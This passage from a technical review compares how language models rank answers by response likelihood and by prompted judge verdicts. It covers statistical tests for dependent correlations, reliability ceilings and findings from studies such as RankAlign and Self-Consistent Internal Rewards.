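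The two correlations are dependent because they use the same human ratings, so the test has to account for how closely the two scores correlate with each other. García‐Pérez compared ten such tests in simulations. With normally distributed data, five of them kept the rate of false positives close to 5%, and he recommends Williams' test first. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two scores with the human ratings, r̄ their average, r₁₂ the correlation between the scores, and n the number of answers. The test statistic is

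t = (r₁ − r₂) · √[(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1))],

where R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂.

Suppose verdict log-odds correlate with human ratings at 0.40 and response likelihood correlates with them at 0.30, across 200 independent answers. If the two scores correlate with each other at r₁₂ = 0.5, t is 1.53 and the p-value is 0.13. If r₁₂ is 0.9, t is 3.46 and the p-value is below 0.001. Closer agreement between the scores makes the same difference easier to detect, because much of the random variation affects both and cancels. Readers therefore need r₁₂ to check the comparison, but García‐Pérez notes that studies rarely report it. The free package *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) runs these tests and also computes a confidence interval for the difference.

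Williams' test has limits. Log-probabilities with a long tail and ratings that pile up at 10 are not normally distributed, and García‐Pérez found that some kinds of non-normal data produced far too many false positives in all five tests. Williams' test can also miss real differences. Deutsch and colleagues weakened an automatic score by letting it use only a random part of each summary. With 16 systems, Williams' test almost never detected that the weakened score was worse than the original. A permutation test that randomly swapped the two scores for individual summaries detected it most often.

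For within-prompt correlations, a simple version of this test swaps the two scores for all answers to a question together. Each swap reverses the sign of the difference between that question's two correlations. If verdict log-odds track the human ranking better on each of five questions, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns is as favourable to them, so the one-sided p-value is 0.031. This version does not assume normal data.

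### The ceiling set by noise

A low correlation may also be due to noise in the scores. A judge that writes a 7 in one run and an 8 in the next cannot correlate perfectly with anything. The reliability of a score is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same answers. If the noise in the two scores is independent,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

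*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this formula to estimate the highest observable correlation between a model's predictions and human ratings.

Response likelihood barely changes when a developer computes it again, so its reliability is about 1.0. If a written rating has a reliability of 0.6, the expected maximum correlation between the two is √0.6, or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.65. The formula is for Pearson's r and is only a rough guide for rank correlations. For normally distributed scores, an r of 0.77 corresponds to a tau of about 0.56, so a tau of 0.50 would be close to the expected maximum. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out that an observed correlation can exceed this maximum by chance.

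The reliability has to match the kind of correlation. Suppose half the variance in a judge's ratings lies between prompts, 30% reflects stable differences between answers to the same prompt, and 20% is noise. The pooled reliability is 0.8, but the within-prompt reliability is only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. Using the pooled figure for a within-prompt correlation would put the ceiling at 0.89 when it should be 0.77.

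Human ratings are noisy too, which puts a ceiling on how well a model's scores can correlate with them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) estimates an average ceiling of 0.90 for correlations with its survey averages. The ceiling is much lower in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges that randomly splits the human raters in half and compares the two halves' average ratings for each occupation. The typical correlation between halves was only 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages and a ceiling of about 0.30.

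Correcting for such low reliability is risky because the result is very uncertain. If a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.25 with these averages, the corrected value would be 0.82. But the reported interval for the correlation between halves is 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40. The corrected value could then be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.8, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

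### Estimating a judge's reliability

The most direct way to estimate a judge's reliability is to run the same prompt repeatedly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models rate 58 responses 50 times each. The reliability of a single rating was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, which puts the ceilings on correlation at 0.76 and 0.88.

These figures depend on the responses as well as the judges. Yagubyan chose good responses of similar quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 for the two responses to each question. The ratings of one response typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs. For responses whose true ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would give a reliability of 0.92. A study should therefore measure reliability on the responses it uses.

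Averaging k ratings raises the reliability from r to

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. Five ratings from GPT-4o-mini would have a reliability of 0.87 and a ceiling of 0.93. For the mathematics judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, averages of eight or more samples were on average within 5% of the scale from the 64-sample score. On a ten-point scale, this is half a point, still enough to reverse the order of two close answers.

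The same formula applies to human raters. *SCRIBE* (2026) estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for material shown out of context and 25–29 for material shown in context.

A verdict probability may hardly change between runs of the same prompt but still depend heavily on the prompt's wording. To measure this dependence, a researcher can write several equivalent prompts, score every answer with each, and average the correlations between the resulting sets of scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* similarly averages correlations over all 45 pairs of ten model variants.

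When Yagubyan reworded a prompt that asked which of two responses was better, the majority choice changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so some of the changes on close questions may be due to chance. Greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority in repeated runs of the original prompt, from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It does not solve the problem of verdicts changing with the prompt's wording.

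If a judge consistently favours particular systems, only adding other judges reduces the resulting error, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows.

### What a study should report

A study that compares response likelihood with prompted judgements should report:

- the correlation coefficient, how it treats ties, and whether it is within-prompt or pooled
- the number of questions and the number of answers to each, as well as the total
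- a confidence interval from resampling whole questions, and also systems if the conclusion is meant to apply to new ones
- for any p-value, which scores the researchers shuffled and how many correlations they tested
- the correlation between the two scores, if the study compares both with a third ranking
- the reliability of each score across repeated runs and reworded prompts, with the uncorrected correlation next to any corrected one

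## How closely do the two routes agree inside one model?

When researchers use one model to score the same texts by response likelihood and by prompted judgement, the two sets of scores usually agree better than chance but far from perfectly. Average correlations range from about 0.1 to 0.8, depending on the task, the models and the wording of the prompts. The highest correlations are due in large part to how researchers chose and pooled the items.

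### Word prediction and grammar

In an early comparison, Hu and Levy (2023) tested three Flan-T5 models (80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family (text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003). For each item, they computed a direct score from the probability of the text and a prompted score from the model's reply to a question about the text.

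They used three types of prompt. The simple prompt asks which word is likely to come next, then gives the start of the sentence, so the model replies right where the sentence breaks off. The instruction prompt makes the same request but opens with "You are a helpful writing assistant". The complex prompt gives the sentence first and the question afterwards, which puts the most text between the sentence and the reply. The grammar tasks have matching versions of all three.

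The table gives Pearson's r between the direct and prompted scores, averaged over models and datasets.

| Task | Items | Prompted score | Simple | Instruction | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a sentence's last word | 606 sentences | Probability of the word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Choose between two last words | 395 pairs | Probability of each word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge sentences one at a time | 735 pairs | Probability of "Yes" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
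| Choose the better of two sentences | 735 pairs | Probability of "1" and "2" | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The correlations generally fall as the task and the prompt become less like plain word prediction, but only the two grammar tasks compare the likelihood of a text with the probability of a verdict. In the two word tasks, the prompted score is still the probability of the word itself, measured after a question instead of after the bare sentence. The correlation of 0.79 is therefore little evidence about judging, and the relevant correlations are those between 0.20 and 0.24.

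Part of the drop between the first row and the others comes from a change in what the researchers correlated. In the first task, they used the log-probability of each sentence's last word. Some words, such as "wings" at the end of a sentence about butterflies, are much easier to guess than others and score well under any prompt. In the other tasks, they used the difference between the two members of a pair, which removes much of this shared variation.

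A correlation between differences also does not measure how often the two scores rank the same sentence higher. Suppose that in three pairs the grammatical sentence leads by 1, 2 and 3 on the direct score and by 2, 1 and 2 on the prompted score. Both scores rank the grammatical sentence higher in every pair, but the correlation is zero.

Agreement also varies widely between models. When the models chose between two sentences after the simple prompt, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45 for four of them, 0.00 for text-curie-001 and −0.32 for the smallest Flan-T5. Leaving out those two raises the average from 0.23 to 0.43, close to the same four models' average of 0.47 for choosing between words. The effect of the prompt varies too. When the two davinci models chose between words, their answers to the complex prompt correlated better with the direct score than their answers to the simple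 one did (0.55 against 0.43, and 0.50 against 0.39).

The direct scores were nearly always at least as accurate as the prompted ones. Hu and Levy therefore warn that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model hasn't learned a grammatical rule. One exception came from a small test in Mandarin Chinese, where text-davinci-003 chose the better sentence 60% of the time by direct score and 80% when prompted.

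These experiments are old and narrow. Hu and Levy left out chat models because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities, and none of their prompts contained worked examples. For whole sentences, the Flan-T5 scores only approximate likelihood, because Hu and Levy hid each word in turn, computed its probability from the rest of the sentence, and added up the logarithms of those probabilities.

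### Larger models and near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a similar comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The direct score was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two sentences. For the prompted score, they asked questions such as "Which sentence is more acceptable?" in eight versions and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". When a prompt showed both sentences, they ran it with the sentences in each order and averaged the results.

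Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but Cohen's kappa between their choices was only about 0.25. Methods with a kappa this low can still agree often. If each chose the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, for example, a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on 86.5% of pairs. The low kappa shows that the methods mostly made their mistakes on different pairs.

For the sizes of the preferences, Pearson's r between a model's direct and prompted scores never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues computed this on 294 pairs, leaving out those on which more than 95% of the models gave the same answer. They wanted items that could reveal differences between models, but the selection also lowers the correlation, because both scores tend to show strong preferences on the easy pairs. The effect is visible in the results for OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.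 The regression results imply these average correlations between an OLMo-2 model's own two scores:

| Items | Average r |
|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 disputed pairs | 0.13 |
| Grammar, all 1,048 pairs | 0.36 |
| Last words of Wikipedia sentences | 0.36 |
| Last words of news sentences | 0.40 |
| Last words of nonsense sentences | 0.16 |
| Last words of random word sequences | 0.19 |

The last four rows come from a second experiment, with 1,000 items of each type. The models had to choose between two words of similar frequency, such as "marriage" and "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh proposing. The two scores agreed more when one word was clearly right, and agreed little in nonsense text, where neither word was correct.

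The study mainly tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its prompted answers should match its own direct scores better than they match those of another, almost identical model. OLMo-2 allows a strict test because its developers released versions that differ only in the random seed, which determines the order of the training data. A model's prompted scores correlated with its own direct scores about as well as with those of its seed variants and other OLMo-2 models. The correlations differed by at most 0.011 on all six sets of items, and no difference was statistically significant.

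So the agreement seems to come from knowledge that similar models share. When a model's prompted answer favors a sentence to which it also assigns high probability, a very similar model would probably assign that sentence high probability too. Song and colleagues point out that this is a null result and that larger closed models might behave differently. In their data, larger models' prompted scores correlated more closely with direct scores on the full grammar set and on all four sets of last words.

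### Candidate answers to questions

Reward models usually score answers rather than sentence pairs. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the two scores on short answers to questions. They studied the generator-validator gap, the mismatch between how likely a model is to produce an answer and how strongly it endorses that answer when asked. Earlier work had mostly checked whether a model endorses its own top answers, but they argued that a consistent model's two scores should correlate over all candidates, including those it would rarely produce, because a judge has to evaluate answers from any source.

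For category membership, for example, the generator prompt is "A poodle is a kind of" and the validator prompt asks whether it is true that a poodle is a mammal. The validator score is the verdict log-odds, with several spellings of "Yes" and "No" added together. The generator score is the log-odds of the answer's first token,

log [p(first token) / (1 − p(first token))].

This measure differs from response likelihood as defined earlier because it excludes the rest of the answer. Using log-odds instead of log-probability matters only for likely answers. A token with a probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.60 and a log-probability of −4.61, but for a token with a probability of 41% the values are −0.36 and −0.89.

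Rodriguez and colleagues tested two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. In the word-substitution task, the question is whether one word can replace another in a sentence. The substitute that people rated highest counts as the correct answer, and the one they rated lowest as the incorrect answer. The table gives Pearson's r before any additional training.

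| Task | Model | All answers | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category membership | Gemma | 0.764 | 0.548 | 0.451 |
| Category membership | Llama | 0.785 | 0.557 | 0.441 |
| Word substitution | Gemma | 0.584 | 0.328 | 0.365 |
| Word substitution | Llama | 0.538 | 0.270 | 0.325 |
| Word substitution | Llama Instruct | 0.497 | 0.266 | 0.316 |
| Last word of a passage | Gemma | – | 0.061 | – |
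| Last word of a passage | Llama | – | 0.093 | – |
| Trivia questions | Gemma | – | 0.194 | – |
| Trivia questions | Llama | – | 0.130 | – |
| Trivia questions | Llama Instruct | – | 0.193 | – |

Individual cases show mismatches in both directions. Gemma agreed that poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was a fairly unlikely continuation of the generator prompt and ranked 554th among all the examples. For olives, "fruit" was the most likely continuation, yet the model said No when asked whether olives are fruit.

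### Why the overall correlation is higher

The correlation over all answers is higher than the correlation within either the correct or the incorrect answers, because both scores tend to be higher for correct answers. The pooled correlation counts this shared difference as agreement.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose half the answers are correct, the two scores have a correlation of w within each class, and the average of each score is g standard deviations higher for correct answers, measured by the spread within a class. The overall correlation is then

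r = (w + g²/4) / (1 + g²/4).

With w = 0.5 and g = 2, r is 0.75, which is close to Gemma's results for category membership. With the same g and no agreement within the classes (w = 0), r would still be 0.5.

For a developer who only wants to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, the difference that both routes show between the two classes is real and useful agreement. Ranking several acceptable answers, or choosing the least bad of several wrong ones, requires agreement within a class.

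The correlation over all answers can be lower than the correlation within one class. In the noble-gas example, response likelihood and verdict log-odds correlate at 0.99 among the four correct answers but at 0.52 over all six, because oganesson's low likelihood makes likelihood separate correct from incorrect answers less clearly.

All the correlations in *RankAlign* are also pooled over questions. The trivia questions and passages have one correct answer each, so their correlations measure whether the model is more willing to say Yes on the questions where it gives the correct answer a high probability. These correlations are between 0.06 and 0.19, which means it is barely more willing. They include no comparison between answers to the same question, so they do not show how well the two scores would agree on several candidate answers to one trivia question.

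### Sensitivity to prompts and test items

Rodriguez and colleagues changed the wording of both prompts for category membership, for example from "Complete the sentence" to "I love poodles and other". Gemma's overall correlation was 0.76 with the original pair of prompts and 0.78, 0.68 and 0.54 with three other pairs. Among correct answers, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.55. A single correlation from one pair of prompts is therefore weak evidence about the model.

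The correlation also depends on the test items. Among incorrect answers, Gemma's correlation was 0.45 on the original test set, a random sample of 1,000 items, half of them incorrect. It was 0.67 on another set of about the same size, limited to ten categories such as tools, vehicles and jewellery. With about 500 incorrect answers, sampling error would typically move a correlation of 0.45 by only about 0.04, so most of the difference must come from the kind of items.

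The older measure of consistency, the share of a model's own top answers that it endorses, ranks the tasks quite differently from the correlation. Gemma endorsed 90.5% of its answers when predicting the last word of a passage, where the correlation was 0.06. It endorsed only 41.5% of its word substitutions, where the correlation was 0.58. A model that answers Yes to almost everything will endorse its own answers, but its verdicts may still vary for reasons unrelated to likelihood.

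For the base Llama model, endorsement was as low as 5.0% for category membership, although the correlation was 0.785. The low endorsement is probably partly a formatting problem. On trivia questions, the same model gave Yes a higher probability than No for every correct answer in the test set, but endorsed only 3.3% of the answers it produced itself. It can't have judged so many of them wrong, because correct answers were often at or near the top of its own ranking. More likely, its most probable reply was often neither Yes nor No, which the log-odds do not show.

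### Training verdicts to follow likelihoods

*RankAlign* is also the name of a training method for closing the gap. It first takes two question-answer pairs whose answers differ in log-probability by at least 2.5. It then adjusts the model so that the probability of "Yes" is higher for the pair with the more likely answer. The loss for each comparison is

−log σ(β[log p(Yes | more likely) − log p(Yes | less likely)]),

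where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), β sets the sensitivity, and "more likely" and "less likely" stand for the validator prompts about the two answers. With β = 1, the loss is 0.13 if the log-probabilities of Yes differ by 2 in the right direction and 2.13 if they differ by 2 in the wrong one. The formula resembles DPO, but DPO compares two responses to one prompt, whereas this loss compares the same response, "Yes", after two prompts.

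The method raised the correlations by 0.318 on average. Gemma's overall correlation rose from 0.764 to 0.942 for category membership and from 0.584 to 0.766 for word substitution. The correlations within each class also rose, reaching 0.875 for correct answers and 0.890 for incorrect answers in the category task. On the same task, ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples raised the overall correlation to 0.867 but lowered the correlation among correct answers from 0.548 to 0.400, so the overall correlation can improve even when the correlation within a class declines.

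Closer agreement sometimes came with much worse verdicts. On trivia questions, training raised Llama Instruct's correlation from 0.193 to 0.654. Before training, the model gave Yes a higher probability than No for 64.3% of the correct answers, and afterwards for none. For the base Llama model, the share fell from 100% to 5.0%. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities of Yes. If both fall by the same amount, neither the loss nor the ranking changes.

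Gemma also became worse at answering trivia questions. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking, fell from 0.528 to 0.096. When Rodriguez and colleagues measured each probability of Yes relative to the original model, as DPO does, the mean reciprocal rank fell only to 0.454, and the correlation was even higher (0.675 compared with 0.568).

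The gains carried over to some new tasks. Training Gemma on category membership raised its correlation on trivia questions by 19.7 points, but training it on trivia questions lowered its correlation on category membership by 20.3 points.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, training likelihoods to follow verdicts. This worked less well and lowered Gemma's correlation for word substitution from 0.584 to 0.471. In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues returned to this direction with a frequency correction and raised correlations by up to 27 points over the best earlier method.

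### Implicit rewards and a prompted judge

Zhou and colleagues studied full-length responses instead of short answers. Their model, Mistral-7B, was self-rewarding, meaning that it trained on its own judgements of its responses. In each of three rounds, it wrote four responses to each of 4,000 prompts. For each response, it then wrote a justification of up to 100 words, followed by a rating from 0 to 5. The researchers paired responses with different ratings and trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO.

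After each round, Zhou and colleagues compared the updated model's written ratings with its implicit reward, which is based on how much training has changed the probability of a response. They counted how often the two measures disagreed on which response was better.

| Round | Pairs from the previous round | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00% | 49.53% |
| 2 | 48.61% | 50.33% |
| 3 | 48.29% | 52.47% |

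Random choices between two options would produce a disagreement rate of 50%. If the rate were 100%, one could predict each preference by reversing the other. The rates correspond to Kendall's tau values between 0.03 and −0.05 within each pair.

If each of the 4,000 prompts supplied one pair, the 95% margin of error around 50% would be about 1.5 percentage points. Four of the six rates would then be consistent with chance, and the other two, 48.29% and 52.47%, would fall just outside the margin in opposite directions. Some prompts may have supplied no pair because the ratings tied. If only 2,000 pairs remained, the margin would be 2.2 points, and only 52.47% would fall outside it. In both cases, the sample is large enough to rule out more than slight agreement in this setting.

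This judge was right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs it did not rate equally, which is no better than guessing. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other score about half the time, however good that score is. This result therefore does not show that implicit rewards and prompted judgements are generally unrelated.

The results for pairs from the previous round also suggest the judge was unreliable. DPO had just trained the model on those pairs, using labels the judge had given one round earlier. According to Zhou and colleagues, the implicit reward's preferences usually stay very close to the training labels. A disagreement rate of about 50% therefore means the judge failed to reproduce its own earlier preferences about half the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest its judgement may have improved in the meantime, or may have failed to improve as expected. Random variation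 between written ratings would have the same effect.

The pairs were also difficult to judge, because both responses came from the same model and so probably differed less in quality than responses from different models would. A judge that rates one response at a time on a six-point scale is unlikely to detect small differences. The experiment would be more informative with a stronger judge, or with the expected rating in place of the written one.

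### Training the judge and the implicit reward together

To reduce the disagreement, Zhou and colleagues developed Self-Consistent Internal Rewards. It replaces the written ratings with the probability that the judge picks a given response over another, averaged over two prompt wordings and both orders of the responses. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the implicit rewards into a second probability for the same preference.

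During training, a penalty pulls each of these probabilities towards the other, but only if the other is confident. Suppose the implicit reward gives response A an 80% probability of being better and the judge gives it 40%. With a confidence threshold of 70%, the judge's probability moves towards 80%, but the implicit reward's does not move towards 40%. Another term rewards confident predictions, because the two probabilities could otherwise agree by both settling at 50%. The model then trains with DPO only on pairs where both methods rank the same response higher.

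Agreement rose well above that of the ordinary self-rewarding model and kept rising over the three rounds. The training penalty may explain this, but the judging format and the choice of pairs may also have contributed. The new judge compares two responses directly, and the researchers counted only pairs on which it gave the same verdict under all its prompts, which leaves out the cases where it was least certain.

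The model's responses also improved. On the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds, while the ordinary self-rewarding model stayed at about 10.7%. Repeating the third round without the penalty gave a win rate of 22.7%, so the penalty accounted for about 2 of the 6 points gained in that round.

### Which results are comparable?

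The table gives the results for models before any training to increase agreement.

| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Levy | 3 Flan-T5, 3 GPT-3 family | Last words | Pearson's r, same word after two prompts | 0.38 to 0.79 |
| Hu and Levy | Same six | Grammar | Pearson's r between preferences | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues | 21 open models | Grammar | Cohen's kappa between choices | About 0.25 |
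| Song and colleagues | 21 open models | Grammar, disputed pairs | Pearson's r between preferences | At most 0.25 |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Gemma 2B, Llama 3B | Category membership | Pooled Pearson's r | 0.76 to 0.79 overall, 0.44 to 0.56 within a class |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Gemma 2B, two Llama 3B | Word substitution | Pooled Pearson's r | 0.50 to 0.58 overall, 0.27 to 0.37 within a class |
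| Rodriguez and colleagues | Gemma 2B, two Llama 3B | Last words and trivia, correct answers only | Pooled Pearson's r | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Its own responses | Disagreement rate, implicit reward against written ratings | 48% to 52% |

The two grammar studies are the most closely matched, since both correlate preferences within sentence pairs and take many of those pairs from BLiMP. Even here, it is fairer to compare Hu and Levy's 0.20 to 0.24 with the average of 0.36 for OLMo-2 on all pairs than with the maximum of 0.25 on disputed pairs.

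The 0.76 for category membership and the 0.20 for grammar are not comparable. The difference between correct and incorrect answers raises the first, while the second compares only the sizes of preferences within pairs. Both kappa and the highest r in the study by Song and colleagues are about 0.25, but the match is not meaningful because kappa measures agreement between choices and r measures agreement between strengths of preference. The disagreement rates are on yet another scale.

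Some studies of the generator-validator gap compare how well a model generates and validates answers, rather than measuring agreement between rankings. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares one measure of how well a model answers factual questions with another of how well it verifies proposed answers. A model could do equally well at both tasks while failing on different facts, so a gap of zero would not imply that its likelihoods and verdicts agree.

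Most of the correlations in the table come from sentence pairs or from answers pooled over many questions. Only Zhou and colleagues compared full-length responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison best-of-n selection requires, and their judge performed close to chance.

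## Why do probabilities and verdicts rank answers differently?

Response likelihood and prompted judgements rank answers differently mainly because all possible answers share a total probability of one, whereas a judge can give every correct answer a full Yes. Differences in wording and length add to the disagreement, as do the extra demands of a judging prompt, which small models often handle badly. Researchers can reduce it by correcting an answer's likelihood for how common its wording is, although this sometimes makes the ranking worse.

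### Competition between correct answers

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of competition between correct answers with 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions share templates. One template asks for a person who received a certain award between two dates, and a wider range of dates allows more correct answers. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in per cent.

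| Measure | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from response likelihood | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Verdict probability | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Verdict probability, other candidates shown | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

Accuracy rose because questions with more correct answers are easier, but the sampled answers agreed less with each other and response likelihood fell. Verdict probability fell a little over half as much as response likelihood, and it barely changed when the judging prompt also listed other candidate answers.

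These averages compare different questions, so they help explain low pooled correlations. Competition between correct answers does not by itself reorder the answers to a single question. If a model split its probability evenly over the seven noble gases, each would have about 14% and still rank above every wrong answer. The ranking is wrong when the split is so uneven that a correct answer gets less probability than an incorrect one, as oganesson does compared with oxygen in the running example.

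### Competition between wordings

Probability can be split unevenly between correct answers because some words are much more common than others. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a question about the name for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, and a good judge accepts both, but most people would write "heart attack".

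Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which is not an option. As a result, "whirlpool bath" can score lower than a wrong option such as "puddle".

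"Surface Form Competition" (Holtzman et al., 2021) reverses questions about causes to test whether an answer loses probability to other wordings of the same idea. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than the better answer, "it was 3 AM". The reversed version measures the probability of "the bar closed" after each of the two causes. The scored words are then the same for both options, so no wordings compete, and GPT-3 gave 3 AM the higher score. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 in the reversed one.

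The results for the whole dataset are less clear. Reversing the questions made plain probability scoring more accurate for four of eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and less accurate for three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are also less natural, so competition between wordings may not be the only difference between the original and reversed questions.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed when unlisted wordings can change a model's choice. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 could not close the gap of 0.20 even if it all belonged to synonyms of "puddle". When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5%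 of their choices. A reward model that scores free-form answers usually has no list of options to limit this competition.

Length has a similar effect, since every extra token lowers the summed log-probability but does not necessarily lower the verdict. In one example from Rodriguez and colleagues, the task is to turn a sentence into an email with at least ten placeholders. A short email with too few placeholders had a higher likelihood than one that followed the instruction.

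Corrections for length and for word frequency are closely related. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by the number of tokens may work partly because tokens tend to be about equally frequent, so that a text's length is a rough measure of its rarity. Linguists have also combined the two corrections. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a score called SLOR, which researchers used in 2017 to match sentence probabilities with people's ratings of how acceptable the sentences were:

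SLOR = (log p(S) − log p_u(S)) / |S|.

Here p(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, p_u(S) is the probability based only on how frequent its words are, and |S| is its length.

### The demands of a judging prompt

A model can also give a bad verdict on an answer that it would handle well when generating text. To give a verdict, it has to interpret a question about a text, relate the question to that text, and reply in a set format. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such requirements task demands. The term comes from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test of understanding because the test also requires memory or self-control.

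Researchers tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their grammar task, similar to Hu and Levy's, compared two ways of choosing between a pair of sentences: directly, from the probabilities the model assigned to them, and by prompting the model for an answer. The direct choices were usually more accurate, but their advantage tended to shrink as models grew. The evidence for this trend in grammar was modest (p = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo families did not show it because their prompted answers stayed near chance at every size tested. The trend was clearer for word prediction (p = 0.005).

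Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the two methods on newer models and sentence pairs in 101 languages. In the seven languages with the most training text, the direct method's lead over prompting for Gemma 3 base models fell from 47.3 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 7.0 at 27 billion. The first figure means the smallest model's prompted choices were barely better than guessing.

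Factors other than size also affect the gap between the two methods. Averaged over all 101 languages, the direct method led by 21.9 points for the chat version of Llama 3 8B and trailed by 6.2 points for the chat version of Gemma 4 31B. It fell behind on Gemma because its accuracy dropped from 85.6% before chat training to 76.1% afterwards, while prompted accuracy dropped only from 84.4% to 82.3%. Chen and Jumelet scored the chat model's sentences inside its chat format, which may explain part of the drop in direct accuracy.

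Direct probabilities can also be less accurate than prompted judgements. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found this for nearly all models it tested on scalar inference, such as understanding "some" to mean "not all".

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found that generative reward models picked the wrong one of two answers on 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve themselves, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt contained the correct answer, overall judging accuracy rose to about 95%, so Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to the models solving problems less well when they judge. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve each problem before judging, with rewards for both steps. Its average judging accuracy rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. Rewarding only correct verdicts closed less than half as much of the gap between solving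 and judging. These experiments compare written verdicts with sampled solutions, so they do not measure response likelihood.

Larger models are unlikely to remove all the causes of disagreement. They usually perform better on judging prompts, but they also divide their probability among more correct answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, going from one to six correct answers lowered the agreement among sampled answers by 15.4 points for the 70B Llama model and by only 5.6 points for the 8B one.

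### Generator and validator in an ideal agent

In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues worked out how the two scores would be related in an ideal agent whose answers and verdicts come from the same beliefs. They consider a fixed question and all possible responses to it. The agent may be unsure which responses are valid, so it gives each possible set *v* of valid responses a probability p(v).

The agent's verdict probability for an answer y is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

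p_V(y) = Σ p(v), over all sets v that contain y.

To answer the question, the agent draws one of these sets at random and picks a response from it. Let π(y | v) be the probability that it picks y from v. This reflects habits such as a preference for common words, and it is zero for any response outside the set. The probability of producing y is therefore a mixture over the sets:

p_G(y) = Σ p(v) · π(y | v), over all sets v that contain y.

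We can also ask the agent for an incorrect answer. It again draws a set, but now picks a response from outside it, with probability π′(y | v):

p_W(y) = Σ p(v) · π′(y | v), over all sets v that do not contain y.

Dividing p_G(y) by p_V(y) gives the average chance of picking y when it is valid, which we can call a. Dividing p_W(y) by 1 − p_V(y) gives b, the average chance of picking y as a wrong answer when it is invalid. So p_G = a · p_V and p_W = b · (1 − p_V), and dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

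p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = [p_G(y) / p_W(y)] · r, where r = b/a.

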